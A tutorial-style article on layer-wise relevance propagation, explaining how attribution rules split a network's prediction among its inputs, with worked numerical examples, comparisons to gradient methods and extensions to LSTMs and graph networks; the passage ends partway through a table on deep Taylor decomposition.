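# Layer-wise relevance propagation for recurrent and graph neural networks

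## What it means to split a prediction among its inputs

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for explaining a single prediction of a trained neural network. It starts from the network's output score and passes it backward, layer by layer, until every input feature has a share, called its relevance. Sebastian Bach and five colleagues introduced the method in 2015 for feed-forward networks such as image classifiers, where the result is a heatmap of the pixels that counted for or against a class. Researchers later extended it to recurrent networks, which process sequences such as sentences, and to graph networks, which process data made of nodes and links, such as molecules and social networks.

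Such explanations can help catch models that make correct predictions for bad reasons. In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues describe a competition-winning image classifier that recognized horses by a copyright tag in the picture. Accuracy figures rarely expose a shortcut like that, but a heatmap can show that the relevance is concentrated on the tag. How far to trust the heatmap depends on what its numbers mean, and they can be interpreted in more than one way.

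### Sensitivity, removal and contribution

A trained network is a function f that takes a list of numbers x₁, x₂, … (such as the pixel values of an image) and returns a score f(x). A classifier returns one score per class, so we first choose which class to explain. We usually explain its raw score, before the final step that turns scores into probabilities. An attribution is a list of numbers R₁, R₂, …, one for each input feature. In text, each word enters the network as a vector of numbers. Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) note in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* that, for most methods, adding up the scores within the vector gives one score for the word.

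The importance of an input can mean at least three things. The first is sensitivity, which is how fast the score changes when the input changes slightly, given by the derivative of f with respect to that input. The second is the effect of removal, which is how much the score falls when the input is taken away, in practice by replacing it with zero or some other neutral value. The third is contribution, which is the part of the score that the input supplied, given that all the parts should add up to the score. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) explains that, for a network that detects cars, sensitivity shows what would make the image more or less of a car, while a decomposition of the score shows what makes it a car.

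*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which sensitivity and contribution rank two inputs in opposite orders. Suppose capital after ten years is 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the sums placed in two investments, and someone puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. The final capital is $115,000. The sensitivities are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar would add far more to the final capital if placed in the second investment. But the first investment produced most of the money, because it contributed $105,000 and the second only $10,000.

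In this example, removing an input lowers the result by exactly that input's contribution. Without the first investment the capital falls by $105,000, and without the second by $10,000. The same holds for any linear model without a bias (a constant term), f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …. Input i contributes the term wᵢxᵢ to the sum, and setting the input to zero lowers the score by wᵢxᵢ. The derivative with respect to the input is the weight wᵢ, which also gives wᵢxᵢ when multiplied by the input. Contribution, removal and sensitivity scaled by the input therefore all give the same number for each input, and these numbers add up to f(x). If the model does have a bias b, they add up to f(x) − b, because the bias belongs to no input.

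Unscaled sensitivity is a poor substitute even in this easy case. Samek and colleagues point out that wᵢ is the same for every example, whether the feature is abundant or absent. The sensitivities also do not sum to the score, and the sign of wᵢ need not show whether the feature supported the decision, because a positive weight on a negative input lowers the score.

### The methods LRP competes with

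Five other attribution methods come up repeatedly in comparisons with LRP.

- Gradient scores an input by the derivative of the output with respect to it, usually squared or taken as an absolute value, which discards the sign.
- Gradient × input multiplies the signed derivative by the input's value. It needs one forward and one backward pass through the network.
- Occlusion replaces one input at a time with zero (or a grey patch, in images) and records how far the score drops. It needs a fresh forward pass for every input it tests.
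- Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, moves in a straight line from a neutral baseline input to the actual one, averages the derivative along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance the feature has moved. The scores add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline.
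- DeepLIFT, from Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, records how far each neuron's activation departs from its activation on a reference input, and passes these differences backward from the output. Its scores, too, are meant to add up to the change in output.

Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT exist largely because derivatives miss the contributions of inputs where a function is flat. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a small network whose output rises with the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1, then stays at 1. When both inputs are 1, a slight change to either leaves the output unchanged, so gradient and gradient × input give both a score of zero. Occlusion also gives both zero, because either input alone is enough to keep the output at 1. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, both measured from a zero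 baseline, divide the output's rise from 0 to 1 equally, giving each input one half.

However, someone has to choose the baseline, which is usually a black image for pictures and a vector of zeros for words. Neither obviously represents the absence of input, and a network may respond oddly to inputs unlike its training data. Occlusion has the same weakness, because covering part of an image with a grey square also produces an unusual input.

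### Why products have no obvious split

Removal counted too little in the flat example, but it counts too much when the score is a product. For example, f = x₁·x₂ has a score of 6 at the point (2, 3). The derivative with respect to x₁ is x₂, which is 3, and multiplying it by x₁ = 2 gives 6. The derivative with respect to x₂ is 2, and multiplying it by x₂ = 3 also gives 6. Gradient × input therefore attributes 6 to each input, or 12 in total, for a score of 6. Removal does the same, because setting either input to zero reduces the score from 6 to 0.

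| Way of splitting x₁·x₂ at (2, 3) | x₁ | x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Removal, one input at a time | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Equal split | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Everything to x₁ | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Integrated gradients from (2, 0) | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Integrated gradients from (1, 1) | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing joint earnings, gives the equal split. It adds the inputs one at a time, credits each with the rise in the score it causes, and averages over the possible orders. If x₁ is added first, the score stays at 0 until x₂ raises it to 6, so x₂ gets the 6. In the other order x₁ gets the 6, and the average is 3 each. Giving the whole score to one factor is also correct, but for a comparison in which the other factor was already in place. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and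 Commey, 2026) illustrates this with the same function at (1, 1), where integrated gradients splits the score evenly from a baseline of (0, 0) and gives all of it to x₂ from a baseline of (1, 0).

When inputs interact, one score per input cannot capture the effect of removing every group of them. For the product x₁x₂ at (2, 3), removing x₁, x₂ or both lowers the output by 6. No attribution method can match all three effects, because the scores would have to satisfy R₁ = 6, R₂ = 6 and R₁ + R₂ = 6. Ancona and colleagues prove a general version for gradient × input, occlusion, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and the ε form of LRP, showing that the scores match the effect of removing every possible group of inputs only if the model behaves linearly.

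Statisticians call it an interaction when the influence of one input depends on the value of another. Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025), in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*, use the product of inputs as the basic example and contrast it with the linear model, for which attribution has a standard definition. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, show that fourteen methods, including LRP variants, are different ways of allocating the effects that inputs have alone and jointly. Their example is a scene classifier whose score for "study room" is 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book, where each variable is 1 if the object is present and 0 if not. With all three present, the score is 5. The Shapley value gives the book its own 3 plus a third of the joint 2, about 3.67. Occlusion gives the book the full 5 and the desk and lamp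 2 each, so the scores total 9.

Deng and colleagues argue that a faithful method should distribute the whole of a joint effect, once, among the inputs involved. This rules out the attributions of 6 and 6 but leaves the proportions open, and even well-founded methods divide the effect differently. In *Distributing Synergy Functions*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) consider x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ with both inputs equal to 2. The Shapley value still splits the score in half, while integrated gradients from zero divides it in proportion to the exponents, 100 to 1. They find the second split much more equitable. For the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), at (1, 3), integrated gradients gives the entire score to x₁, and the Shapley value gives half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented integrated gradients, concede that preferring one result over the other seems "somewhat subjective".

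These differences also appear in real models. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues covering six attribution methods and four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) notes that even when two methods agree, neither may be faithful to the model.

LRP requires conservation, meaning that the relevance leaving a layer equals the relevance entering it, so the input scores should sum to the output. For the product, this rules out scores of 6 and 6 but allows 3 and 3, 6 and 0, or even 100 and −94. Choosing among these requires another criterion.

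### Why recurrent and graph networks are harder

This problem is mostly hidden in an ordinary feed-forward network. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the neurons below it and passes the result through a simple function of one variable, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The weighted sum is the linear case again, where each term is a natural share. The one-variable function has a single input, so there is nothing to split. The network as a whole is far from linear, and its inputs interact heavily, but no single step multiplies two signals together. A method that works one layer at a time can therefore rely largely on the linear case.

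A recurrent network processes a sequence one element at a time. At each step it combines the current element, such as a word, with an internal state that summarizes the earlier elements, and passes the updated state to the next step. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a recurrent network that controls its memory with gates. A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a signal, blocking it when the number is near 0 and letting it through when the number is near 1. The network computes both the gate and the signal from the current element and the previous state, so every gate creates a product in which both factors depend on the input.

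Suppose a signal of 3 is multiplied by a gate of 0.5, giving 1.5. The gate added 1.5 compared with a closed gate, but removed 1.5 compared with a fully open one, so even the sign of its contribution depends on the comparison. The rules for applying LRP to LSTMs differ mainly in how they treat this product, and the choice recurs at every step of the sequence. An early word can affect the final score both through what the memory stored of it and through its influence on later gates, which control how much of the memory is kept. DeepLIFT has the same problem. *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016), an early account of the method, proposed a rule for products, which gives 3 and 3 in the example above. But Arras and colleagues report that DeepLIFT was not designed for multiplicative connections, and in 2019 they still regarded its extension to recurrent networks as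 an open question.

Graph neural networks pose a different difficulty because they use part of their input again at every layer. The input is a set of nodes, each with some features, and the links between them. In a molecule, these are the atoms and the bonds. Each layer uses the links to update every node's representation from those of its neighbors, so after three layers a node's representation can reflect nodes three links away. An image classifier, by contrast, takes in the pixels only at the first layer, and the later layers apply fixed weights to the previous layer's output.

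The links therefore multiply one another. If a node feature of 3 crosses a link of strength 2 once in each of two layers, and everything else is left out, the score is 2·2·3 = 12. Gradient × input assigns 12 to the feature and 24 to the link, because the link's strength enters twice, so the total is three times the score. Integrated gradients from zero assigns 4 to the feature and 8 to the link, which add up to the score, but the 8 combines the link's contributions in both layers. In a larger graph, information from one node reaches the output by many routes, and a link may matter only in combination with the link that follows it, which a single score per link cannot show. GNN-LRP, the extension of LRP to graph networks, instead assigns relevance to walks, which are sequences of nodes with one node for each layer.

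## How relevance is passed back through one layer

LRP starts by running the trained network on one input as usual and recording every neuron's activation, which is the number the neuron sends to the next layer. It then gives the output neuron a relevance equal to its score, f(x). *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015), which introduced the method, sets out constraints that any formula for passing this relevance back must satisfy, but does not prescribe a single formula.

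### Messages and conservation

Take two neighboring layers, and let j stand for any neuron in the lower layer and k for any neuron in the upper one. Each upper neuron k holds some relevance Rₖ and divides it into messages to the neurons that feed it. Write mⱼₖ for the message from k down to j. The messages have to satisfy two equations:

Σⱼ mⱼₖ = Rₖ (the messages leaving k add up to its relevance)

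Rⱼ = Σₖ mⱼₖ (the relevance of j is the sum of the messages reaching it)

The equation for messages leaving a neuron is called local conservation. It implies that adjacent layers have the same total relevance. The relevance of all the lower neurons adds up to Σⱼ Σₖ mⱼₖ. This sum includes every message exactly once, so we can group the messages by sender instead of by receiver, which gives Σₖ Σⱼ mⱼₖ. By local conservation, this equals Σₖ Rₖ, the total relevance of the upper layer. Since the top layer's total is f(x), repeating the step down to the inputs shows that the input scores also add up to f(x), which is called global conservation.

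Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, compare this to the conservation of electric charge in a circuit. They also point out that the principle applies to any computation without loops. A recurrent network has no loops once we unroll it by drawing a separate copy of its cell for every step of the sequence.

Conservation does not guarantee sensible signs. Bach and colleagues show this with a linear classifier, where they divide the relevance in proportion to the absolute size of each term. Suppose terms of 3 and −1 produce a score of 2. Their absolute sizes are 3 and 1, so they receive 1.5 and 0.5. The total is correct, but the term that lowered the score now appears to support it. The natural division, which gives each term its own value of 3 or −1, has the same total.

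### The propagation rules

To choose among the possible divisions, LRP looks at what each neuron contributed during the prediction. Neuron k first computes a weighted sum

zₖ = Σⱼ aⱼwⱼₖ + bₖ

where aⱼ is the activation of neuron j, wⱼₖ is the weight of the connection from j to k, and bₖ is the bias. It then applies an activation function to zₖ, often the ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The product zⱼₖ = aⱼwⱼₖ is the contribution of j to k.

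The basic rule, LRP-0, divides relevance in proportion to these contributions:

mⱼₖ = (zⱼₖ / zₖ) · Rₖ

A neuron that supplied half of the sum receives half of the relevance. If a neuron's contribution has the opposite sign to the sum, the message it receives has the opposite sign to Rₖ. Negative relevance can therefore become positive in a lower layer, when an input weakens a neuron that was lowering the score.

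Bach and colleagues applied this rule to a network that recognized handwritten digits with 98.25% accuracy. For an image of a 2, they also explained the score for class 6, which was negative overall. The lower part of the digit received strongly positive relevance, because a 6 has a similar shape there. The arc at the top received strongly negative relevance, because a 6 has no such arc.

Once we know Rₖ, its division depends only on the weighted sum, so LRP passes relevance through the activation function unchanged. Bach and colleagues note that the rule therefore works even for activation functions that have no derivative.

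LRP-0 has an obvious weakness, which is that zₖ can be close to zero. LRP-ε adds a small positive number ε to the size of the denominator:

mⱼₖ = zⱼₖ / (zₖ + ε·sign(zₖ)) · Rₖ

Here sign(zₖ) is 1 when zₖ is zero or positive and −1 when it is negative, so the added term always moves the denominator away from zero. Some papers leave out the sign, which is harmless in a ReLU layer because only neurons with positive sums have relevance to pass on. With other activation functions, neurons with negative sums can also have relevance, and adding ε = 0.1 to a sum of −0.1 would cause the division by zero that ε is meant to prevent.

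LRP-ε messages have the same signs as LRP-0 messages but are smaller. Neuron k passes on the fraction |zₖ| / (|zₖ| + ε) of what it would pass on under LRP-0, and the rest is lost. With ε = 0.1, a neuron whose sum is 3 loses about 3% of its relevance, and one whose sum is 0.1 loses half. The rule mostly reduces the relevance passed back by neurons whose inputs were weak or contradictory, and a large ε leaves only the most prominent parts of the explanation.

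Montavon, Binder and colleagues (2019), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, are the source of LRP-γ, which reduces the influence of negative contributions in another way. It replaces each weight w by w + γw⁺, where w⁺ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise, and γ is a number the user chooses:

mⱼₖ = aⱼ(wⱼₖ + γwⱼₖ⁺) / (Σᵢ aᵢ(wᵢₖ + γwᵢₖ⁺) + bₖ + γbₖ⁺) · Rₖ

The index i in the denominator runs over all the lower neurons, including j. With γ = 0 the rule is the same as LRP-0, and with γ = 1 every positive weight counts double. The rule assumes that activations are never negative, as after a ReLU, because a positive weight on a negative activation makes a negative contribution. Signals in an LSTM can have either sign, so researchers have generally used LRP-ε for its weighted sums instead.

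As γ grows without limit, LRP-γ approaches the z+ rule, which passes relevance only along positive contributions:

mⱼₖ = zⱼₖ⁺ / (Σᵢ zᵢₖ⁺ + bₖ⁺) · Rₖ

The z+ rule never reverses the sign of the relevance it passes back. If the output score is positive and every layer uses the rule, no input can receive negative relevance, so the result cannot show evidence against the prediction. The rule doesn't require choosing ε or γ, but in deep networks its scores can become almost independent of the later layers.

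The z+ rule belongs to a family of rules that divide relevance separately among positive and negative contributions. The positive ones share α times the relevance and the negative ones share −β times it, with α − β = 1 so that the total is conserved. The z+ rule has α = 1 and β = 0, so it is also called LRP-α1β0. In the 2015 paper, Bach and colleagues put a plus sign in front of β, so their condition is α + β = 1, and what later papers call α = 2, β = 1 is α = 2, β = −1 in their notation.

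People often use different rules for different layers. Samek and colleagues recommend LRP-0 only for simple functions such as the top layers of an image classifier, LRP-ε for the upper layers more generally, and LRP-γ or the α–β rules for the lower ones. They limit LRP-0 because it closely follows the gradient, which in a deep ReLU network can change abruptly between almost identical inputs. The resulting heatmaps are noisy, with positive and negative scores scattered over neighboring pixels. Favoring positive contributions gives smoother heatmaps, but partly by discarding negative evidence.

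The best combination of rules can depend on the network. LRP-ε worked well in every layer of a text classifier, and the z+ rule, which tends to spread relevance too widely in ordinary image classifiers, worked well in a network that answers questions about pictures. When explanation quality can be tested, one option is to try several combinations and select the best. The rules can also be derived from Taylor expansions at each neuron, which gives reasons for some of these choices.

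### A network with two inputs

A small network shows how much the choice of rule matters. Let the inputs be x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, with two hidden neurons and no biases:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) = 3

h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ − 0.5x₂) = 1

output = h₁ − h₂ = 2

LRP-0 divides the output's relevance of 2 between the hidden neurons in proportion to their contributions, which were 3 and −1. They receive (3/2)·2 = 3 and (−1/2)·2 = −1.

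Next, h₁ divides its relevance of 3 between its inputs. They contributed 1 and 2, so x₁ receives 1 and x₂ receives 2. The inputs of h₂ contributed 2 and −1 to a sum of 1. Since h₂ has a relevance of −1, x₁ receives −2 and x₂ receives 1. The message to x₂ is positive because x₂ reduced the activation of h₂, which was lowering the output. Adding the messages gives 1 − 2 = −1 for x₁ and 2 + 1 = 3 for x₂.

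Gradient × input gives the same result. Near this input the output equals (x₁ + x₂) − (2x₁ − 0.5x₂) = −x₁ + 1.5x₂. The derivatives are −1 and 1.5, and multiplying them by the inputs gives −1 and 3.

We now apply the z+ rule between the inputs and the hidden neurons, and keep LRP-0 for the layer above. Nothing changes for h₁, because both of its inputs made positive contributions. For h₂, only x₁ made a positive contribution, so x₁ receives all of h₂'s relevance of −1 and x₂ receives none. The scores become 1 − 1 = 0 for x₁ and 2 for x₂.

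| Rule | x₁ | x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 in both layers | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| LRP-ε in both layers, ε = 0.1 | −0.81 | 2.71 | 1.90 |
| LRP-γ in the lower layer, γ = 1 | −0.33 | 2.33 | 2 |
| z+ in the lower layer | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| z+ in both layers | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2 |

Four of the five rows add up exactly to the output, but x₁ counts against the prediction in two of them, is irrelevant in one, and supports the prediction in one, so we can't use conservation to decide which of the four is right.

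Removing each input in turn does not show which rule is right either. If we set x₁ to zero, h₁ falls to 2 and h₂ to 0, so the output stays at 2, which agrees with the z+ score of 0 for x₁. If we set x₂ to zero, h₁ falls to 1 and h₂ rises to 2, so the output drops from 2 to −1, which agrees with the LRP-0 score of 3 for x₂. The two effects sum to 3, so no rule that conserves a score of 2 can reproduce both. The LRP-0 score of −1 for x₁ is still informative, because a slight increase in x₁ lowers the output.

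### When LRP equals gradient × input

The agreement between LRP-0 and gradient × input in this network is no accident. To see why, write each neuron's relevance as its activation times a factor, Rₖ = aₖcₖ. At the output, the relevance equals the score, so the factor is 1. Inserting this form into LRP-0 gives

Rⱼ = aⱼ · Σₖ wⱼₖ · (aₖ / zₖ) · cₖ

The sum is therefore the factor cⱼ for the lower neuron. It matches the chain rule, which is used to compute derivatives backward through a network, except that LRP-0 has the ratio aₖ / zₖ in place of the slope of the activation function. The ratio and the slope are both 1 for an active ReLU and both 0 for an inactive one. With ReLUs, each factor is therefore the derivative of the output with respect to that neuron, and the relevance of an input is its value times its derivative.

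Shrikumar and colleagues proved this equivalence in *Not Just a Black Box*, including max-pooling layers, which pass on only the largest of several activations. Here LRP gives all the relevance to the largest activation, and the derivative is likewise 1 for that neuron and 0 for the others. The exact conditions are:

- every layer uses LRP-0, with no stabilizer, and the relevance starts from the raw output score
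- the only nonlinear operations are ReLU and max-pooling
- the denominator zₖ includes the bias

Shrikumar and colleagues state the result for all piecewise linear activation functions, which is a little too broad. The function min(x, 1), for example, is piecewise linear, but at x = 2 its slope is 0 and its ratio of output to input is 0.5, so the two methods disagree. The proof works only if every piece lies on a line through the origin, as both pieces of the ReLU do.

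Because of this equivalence, LRP-0 fails wherever gradient × input does. Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network to detect 200-letter DNA sequences that contained both of the short patterns GATA and CAGATG. In the one sequence they display, DeepLIFT found both patterns, but gradient × input missed GATA, and LRP-0 would have missed it too. We can't tell from one example how often this happens.

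The equivalence does not hold for an LSTM, because of both its activation functions and its products. An LSTM passes its signals through tanh, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. At an input of 2, tanh is about 0.96, so the ratio of output to input is 0.48, but the slope is only 0.07. LRP-0 therefore passes back nearly seven times as much as gradient × input. Ancona and colleagues show that LRP-0 can still be written as a modified gradient, with the ratio in place of the slope. For tanh, this ratio is the average slope between zero and the actual input, which makes it a reasonable substitute.

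The gates use a different S-shaped function, the sigmoid, which runs from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when its input is zero, so its ratio of output to input grows without limit as the input approaches zero. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP-ε failed to produce meaningful scores in digit classifiers built with sigmoids, because most of the relevance went to a few pixels. They suspect this growing ratio is the cause.

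These formulas only divide relevance among the terms of a weighted sum, but an LSTM also multiplies gates by signals, whichever activation functions it uses. LRP needs an additional rule for these multiplications. The modified gradient of Ancona and colleagues covers recurrent networks only if they contain no such multiplications.

### Contributions that cancel

When large contributions nearly cancel, LRP-0 can give scores far larger than the relevance it is distributing. Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 1, and its two inputs contributed 10 and −9.9. The sum is 0.1, so the messages are (10/0.1)·1 = 100 and (−9.9/0.1)·1 = −99. They add up to 1, as conservation requires, but each is about 100 times the neuron's relevance in magnitude.

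| Rule | Input contributing 10 | Input contributing −9.9 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 100 | −99 | 1 |
| LRP-ε, ε = 0.1 | 50 | −49.5 | 0.5 |
| LRP-ε, ε = 1 | 9.09 | −9 | 0.09 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | 1.98 | −0.98 | 1 |
| z+ | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Such scores are also unstable. If the second contribution changes by about 1%, from −9.9 to −9.8, while the neuron's relevance stays at 1, both scores shrink by about half, to 50 and −49.

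In a ReLU network that uses LRP-0 throughout, a neuron's relevance is its activation times a derivative, so it shrinks along with the sum. In the example, an activation of 0.1 and a relevance of 1 imply a derivative of 10. With the same derivative, if the sum drops to 0.01, the relevance drops to 0.1, and the messages stay near 100 and −100 instead of growing tenfold. Very large messages are a greater danger with a sigmoid, because its activation stays near 0.5 when the sum is close to zero, so the relevance need not shrink with the sum.

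The original purpose of ε was to prevent division by a tiny number, but for a ReLU network the calculation needs no division. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) therefore prefers to compute LRP-0 as gradient × input, arguing that the value of ε is rather arbitrary and that a non-zero value may add noise or weaken the explanation. In a ReLU network, setting ε above zero is a choice to filter out neurons with small sums.

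That may be a sensible choice, but it loses relevance. With ε = 0.1 the two messages are 50 and −49.5, so half of the neuron's relevance is lost and the scores are still very large. With ε = 1 the scores are more moderate, but 91% of the relevance is lost. Losses also accumulate with depth. If every neuron has a sum of 1 and ε is 0.1, each layer keeps 1/1.1 of the relevance, and after ten layers only 39% is left.

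The right size of ε depends on the typical size of the sums, so a value from one network may not suit another. Samek and colleagues used 0.001 for the LSTM in their question-answering network. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) used 0.1 in every layer of a ReLU network that modeled the Lorenz-63 system, a standard three-variable example of chaos. The scores resembled gradient × input, as expected from the equivalence, but the relatively large ε made their distribution smoother.

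LRP-γ and the z+ rule control the size of the scores without absorbing relevance, but they do this by changing each input's share of it. In the example, the z+ rule assigns no relevance to the second input, even though that input reduces the neuron's sum from 10 to 0.1.

### Relevance that ends in the biases

Biases also absorb relevance. We can treat a bias as an extra neuron whose activation is always 1 and whose weight is bₖ. This neuron receives a share of the relevance but has no inputs to pass it on to. Arras and colleagues describe this relevance as trapped. Under LRP-0, the messages to the real inputs add up to Rₖ·(1 − bₖ/zₖ) instead of Rₖ.

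For example, suppose the inputs contribute 2 and 1, the bias is 3, and the relevance is 6. The inputs receive 2 and 1, and the remaining 3 stays in the bias. With a negative bias, the inputs can receive more relevance than arrived. If the inputs contribute 4 and 2 and the bias is −5, the sum is 1. When the relevance is also 1, the inputs receive 4 and 2, six times that amount in total, and the bias receives −5.

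The missing part can be the entire prediction. In the earlier example, the output rises with x₁ + x₂ only until the sum reaches 1, which a network can compute as 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂). When both inputs are 1, the ReLU outputs 0, so the output's bias of 1 receives all the relevance and LRP-0 gives both inputs a score of zero. LRP-ε, LRP-γ and the z+ rule also give zero, because none of them can pass relevance through a neuron that contributed nothing.

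Favoring positive contributions helps conserve relevance when biases are negative. In the example with a bias of −5, LRP-γ with γ = 1 raises the contributions to 8 and 4 but leaves the bias unchanged. The inputs then receive 8/7 and 4/7, for a total of about 1.7 instead of 6. The z+ rule brings the total to exactly 1. *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks* (2020) likewise notes that LRP conserves the prediction better than gradient × input when biases are negative. With the positive bias of 3, however, neither rule changes anything, because the bias is also a positive contribution.

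One remedy is to leave the bias out of the denominator. In the example with a bias of 3, the inputs would then receive 4 and 2, which add up to 6. Bach and colleagues mention another remedy, which is to redistribute the bias's share among the inputs afterward. Both remedies restore the total, but they credit the inputs with something the network would have added without them. Redistributing the share equally would even give relevance to an input of zero. Leaving the relevance in the bias at least keeps the gap in the total visible.

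Comparing the sum of the input scores with the output is therefore useful. A large gap shows that biases or the stabilizer have absorbed much of the relevance. A small gap does not rule this out, since losses to positive biases and gains from negative ones can offset each other.

### Computing the scores with ordinary derivatives

Libraries such as PyTorch and TensorFlow can compute a network's derivatives automatically by recording the operations in the forward pass and then applying the chain rule to them in reverse. Because LRP closely resembles the chain rule, we can make the same libraries compute relevance by rewriting the forward pass.

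*Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks* describes how to do this. Let w′ and b′ be the weights and biases that a rule uses in its proportions. For LRP-0 these are the ordinary ones, for LRP-γ they are w + γw⁺ and b + γb⁺, and for the z+ rule after a ReLU they are w⁺ and b⁺. For each neuron, the program computes the usual activation aₖ and also the modified sum pₖ = Σⱼ aⱼw′ⱼₖ + b′ₖ. It then replaces the activation with

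qₖ = pₖ · [aₖ / pₖ]

The brackets mark a number that the software must treat as a constant, which programmers call detaching. The value of qₖ is still aₖ, so the prediction does not change, but the derivative of qₖ with respect to aⱼ is now w′ⱼₖ · aₖ / pₖ. When we multiply the derivatives from the chain rule by the inputs, we get exactly the relevance that the chosen rule would have assigned. The program needs to guard against a pₖ of zero, which occurs under the z+ rule when a neuron has no positive contributions.

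In the two-input network, with the z+ rule in the lower layer, h₁ remains x₁ + x₂. For h₂, the modified sum keeps only the positive weight, so p₂ = 2x₁ = 2. The actual activation is 1, so the constant is 1/2 and the rewritten neuron is 2x₁ · 1/2 = x₁. The output becomes (x₁ + x₂) − x₁ = x₂. It still equals 2, but its derivatives are now 0 and 1. Multiplying them by the inputs gives 0 and 2, the same scores as before.

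For LRP-ε, the program multiplies the ordinary sum zₖ by the constant aₖ / (zₖ + ε·sign(zₖ)). The result falls slightly short of aₖ, so the program adds the difference as another constant. This difference receives no relevance because the derivative of a constant is zero, and it corresponds to the relevance that the stabilizer ε absorbs.

Ancona and colleagues get the same scores without changing the forward pass. In the backward pass, they replace the slope of each activation function with the ratio of its output to its input, with a small ε in the denominator, which takes only a few lines of code. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) uses the software's own record of operations to pass relevance from one operation to the next, much as the software would pass derivatives.

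Even with these shortcuts, someone has to choose a rule for each kind of layer. Some layers also need preparation. For instance, batch normalization rescales activations using statistics from training, and Samek and colleagues merge it with the neighboring weighted sum before applying LRP.

LRP is fast because each explanation takes only one forward and one backward pass. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) timed three methods on VGG-16, a widely used image classifier. LRP produced 204 explanations per second, compared with 5.8 for integrated gradients and 2.4 for occlusion.

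## Taylor expansion as a justification for the rules

Conservation rules out few propagation rules, and researchers at first chose among the rest mainly by trying them. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, wanted to derive the rules from a mathematical principle instead. They require the scores to be nonnegative and add up to the output, but a heatmap that explains nothing can also meet these requirements, for example by spreading the output evenly over all pixels or assigning all of it to the first one. They therefore add the Taylor expansion and call the resulting theory deep Taylor decomposition.

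### Expanding the whole network at once

A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function by its value at a reference point x̃, plus its slopes there multiplied by the distance moved:

f(x) ≈ f(x̃) + Σᵢ (∂f/∂xᵢ at x̃) · (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)

If f(x̃) = 0, the reference point x̃ is called a root point. The first term then disappears, leaving a sum with one term per input, which can serve as that input's relevance. The approximation omits the higher-order terms. Most of these involve several inputs, so there is no obvious way to assign them to individual inputs.

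A good root point lacks whatever the network detected and otherwise resembles the input. For a network that detects buildings, Montavon and colleagues imagine the input photograph with the building blurred and the trees and sky unchanged. The difference x − x̃ contains only the building. They suggest using the nearest root. If the function is smooth, this choice also guarantees that no score is negative.

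In practice this works badly for a deep network. Finding the nearest root requires a slow search that may fail. The root may also differ from the input by only a tiny, meaningless perturbation, because small changes can alter a network's output drastically. Expanding at a point very close to the input avoids the search, but almost all of the output then stays in the term f(x̃), which is not assigned to any input feature. The remaining scores are proportional to the squared derivatives, which measure sensitivity.

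The expansion is exact for a ReLU network without biases, because multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. Montavon and colleagues point out in their 2017 tutorial that we can therefore shrink the input almost to zero without changing the gradient, and use the result as the root point. The scores are then gradient × input. But they also contain the gradient's noise, which the theory was meant to avoid. Deep Taylor decomposition therefore replaces the single expansion with a small one for each neuron.

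### One neuron and several root points

The neuron h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ − 0.5x₂) from the earlier two-input network has activation 1 when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, and we set its relevance to 1 as well. The root points form the line 2x₁ = 0.5x₂. The slope of the ReLU is undefined on this line, so by convention we use the slopes on the active side, 2 and −0.5. For a root point (x̃₁, x̃₂), the relevance of x₁ is then 2(1 − x̃₁), and that of x₂ is −0.5(2 − x̃₂).

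To pick a point on the line, we start at the input and move along some direction v until the neuron's weighted sum z reaches zero. This happens at x̃ = x − t·v, where t = z / Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ. Substituting this into the expansion gives a general propagation rule for a neuron with relevance R:

Rⱼ = (wⱼvⱼ / Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ) · R

Every choice of direction therefore produces a rule.

| Direction of the search | Root point | x₁ | x₂ | Resulting rule |
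|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the origin | (0, 0) | 2 | −1 | LRP-0 |
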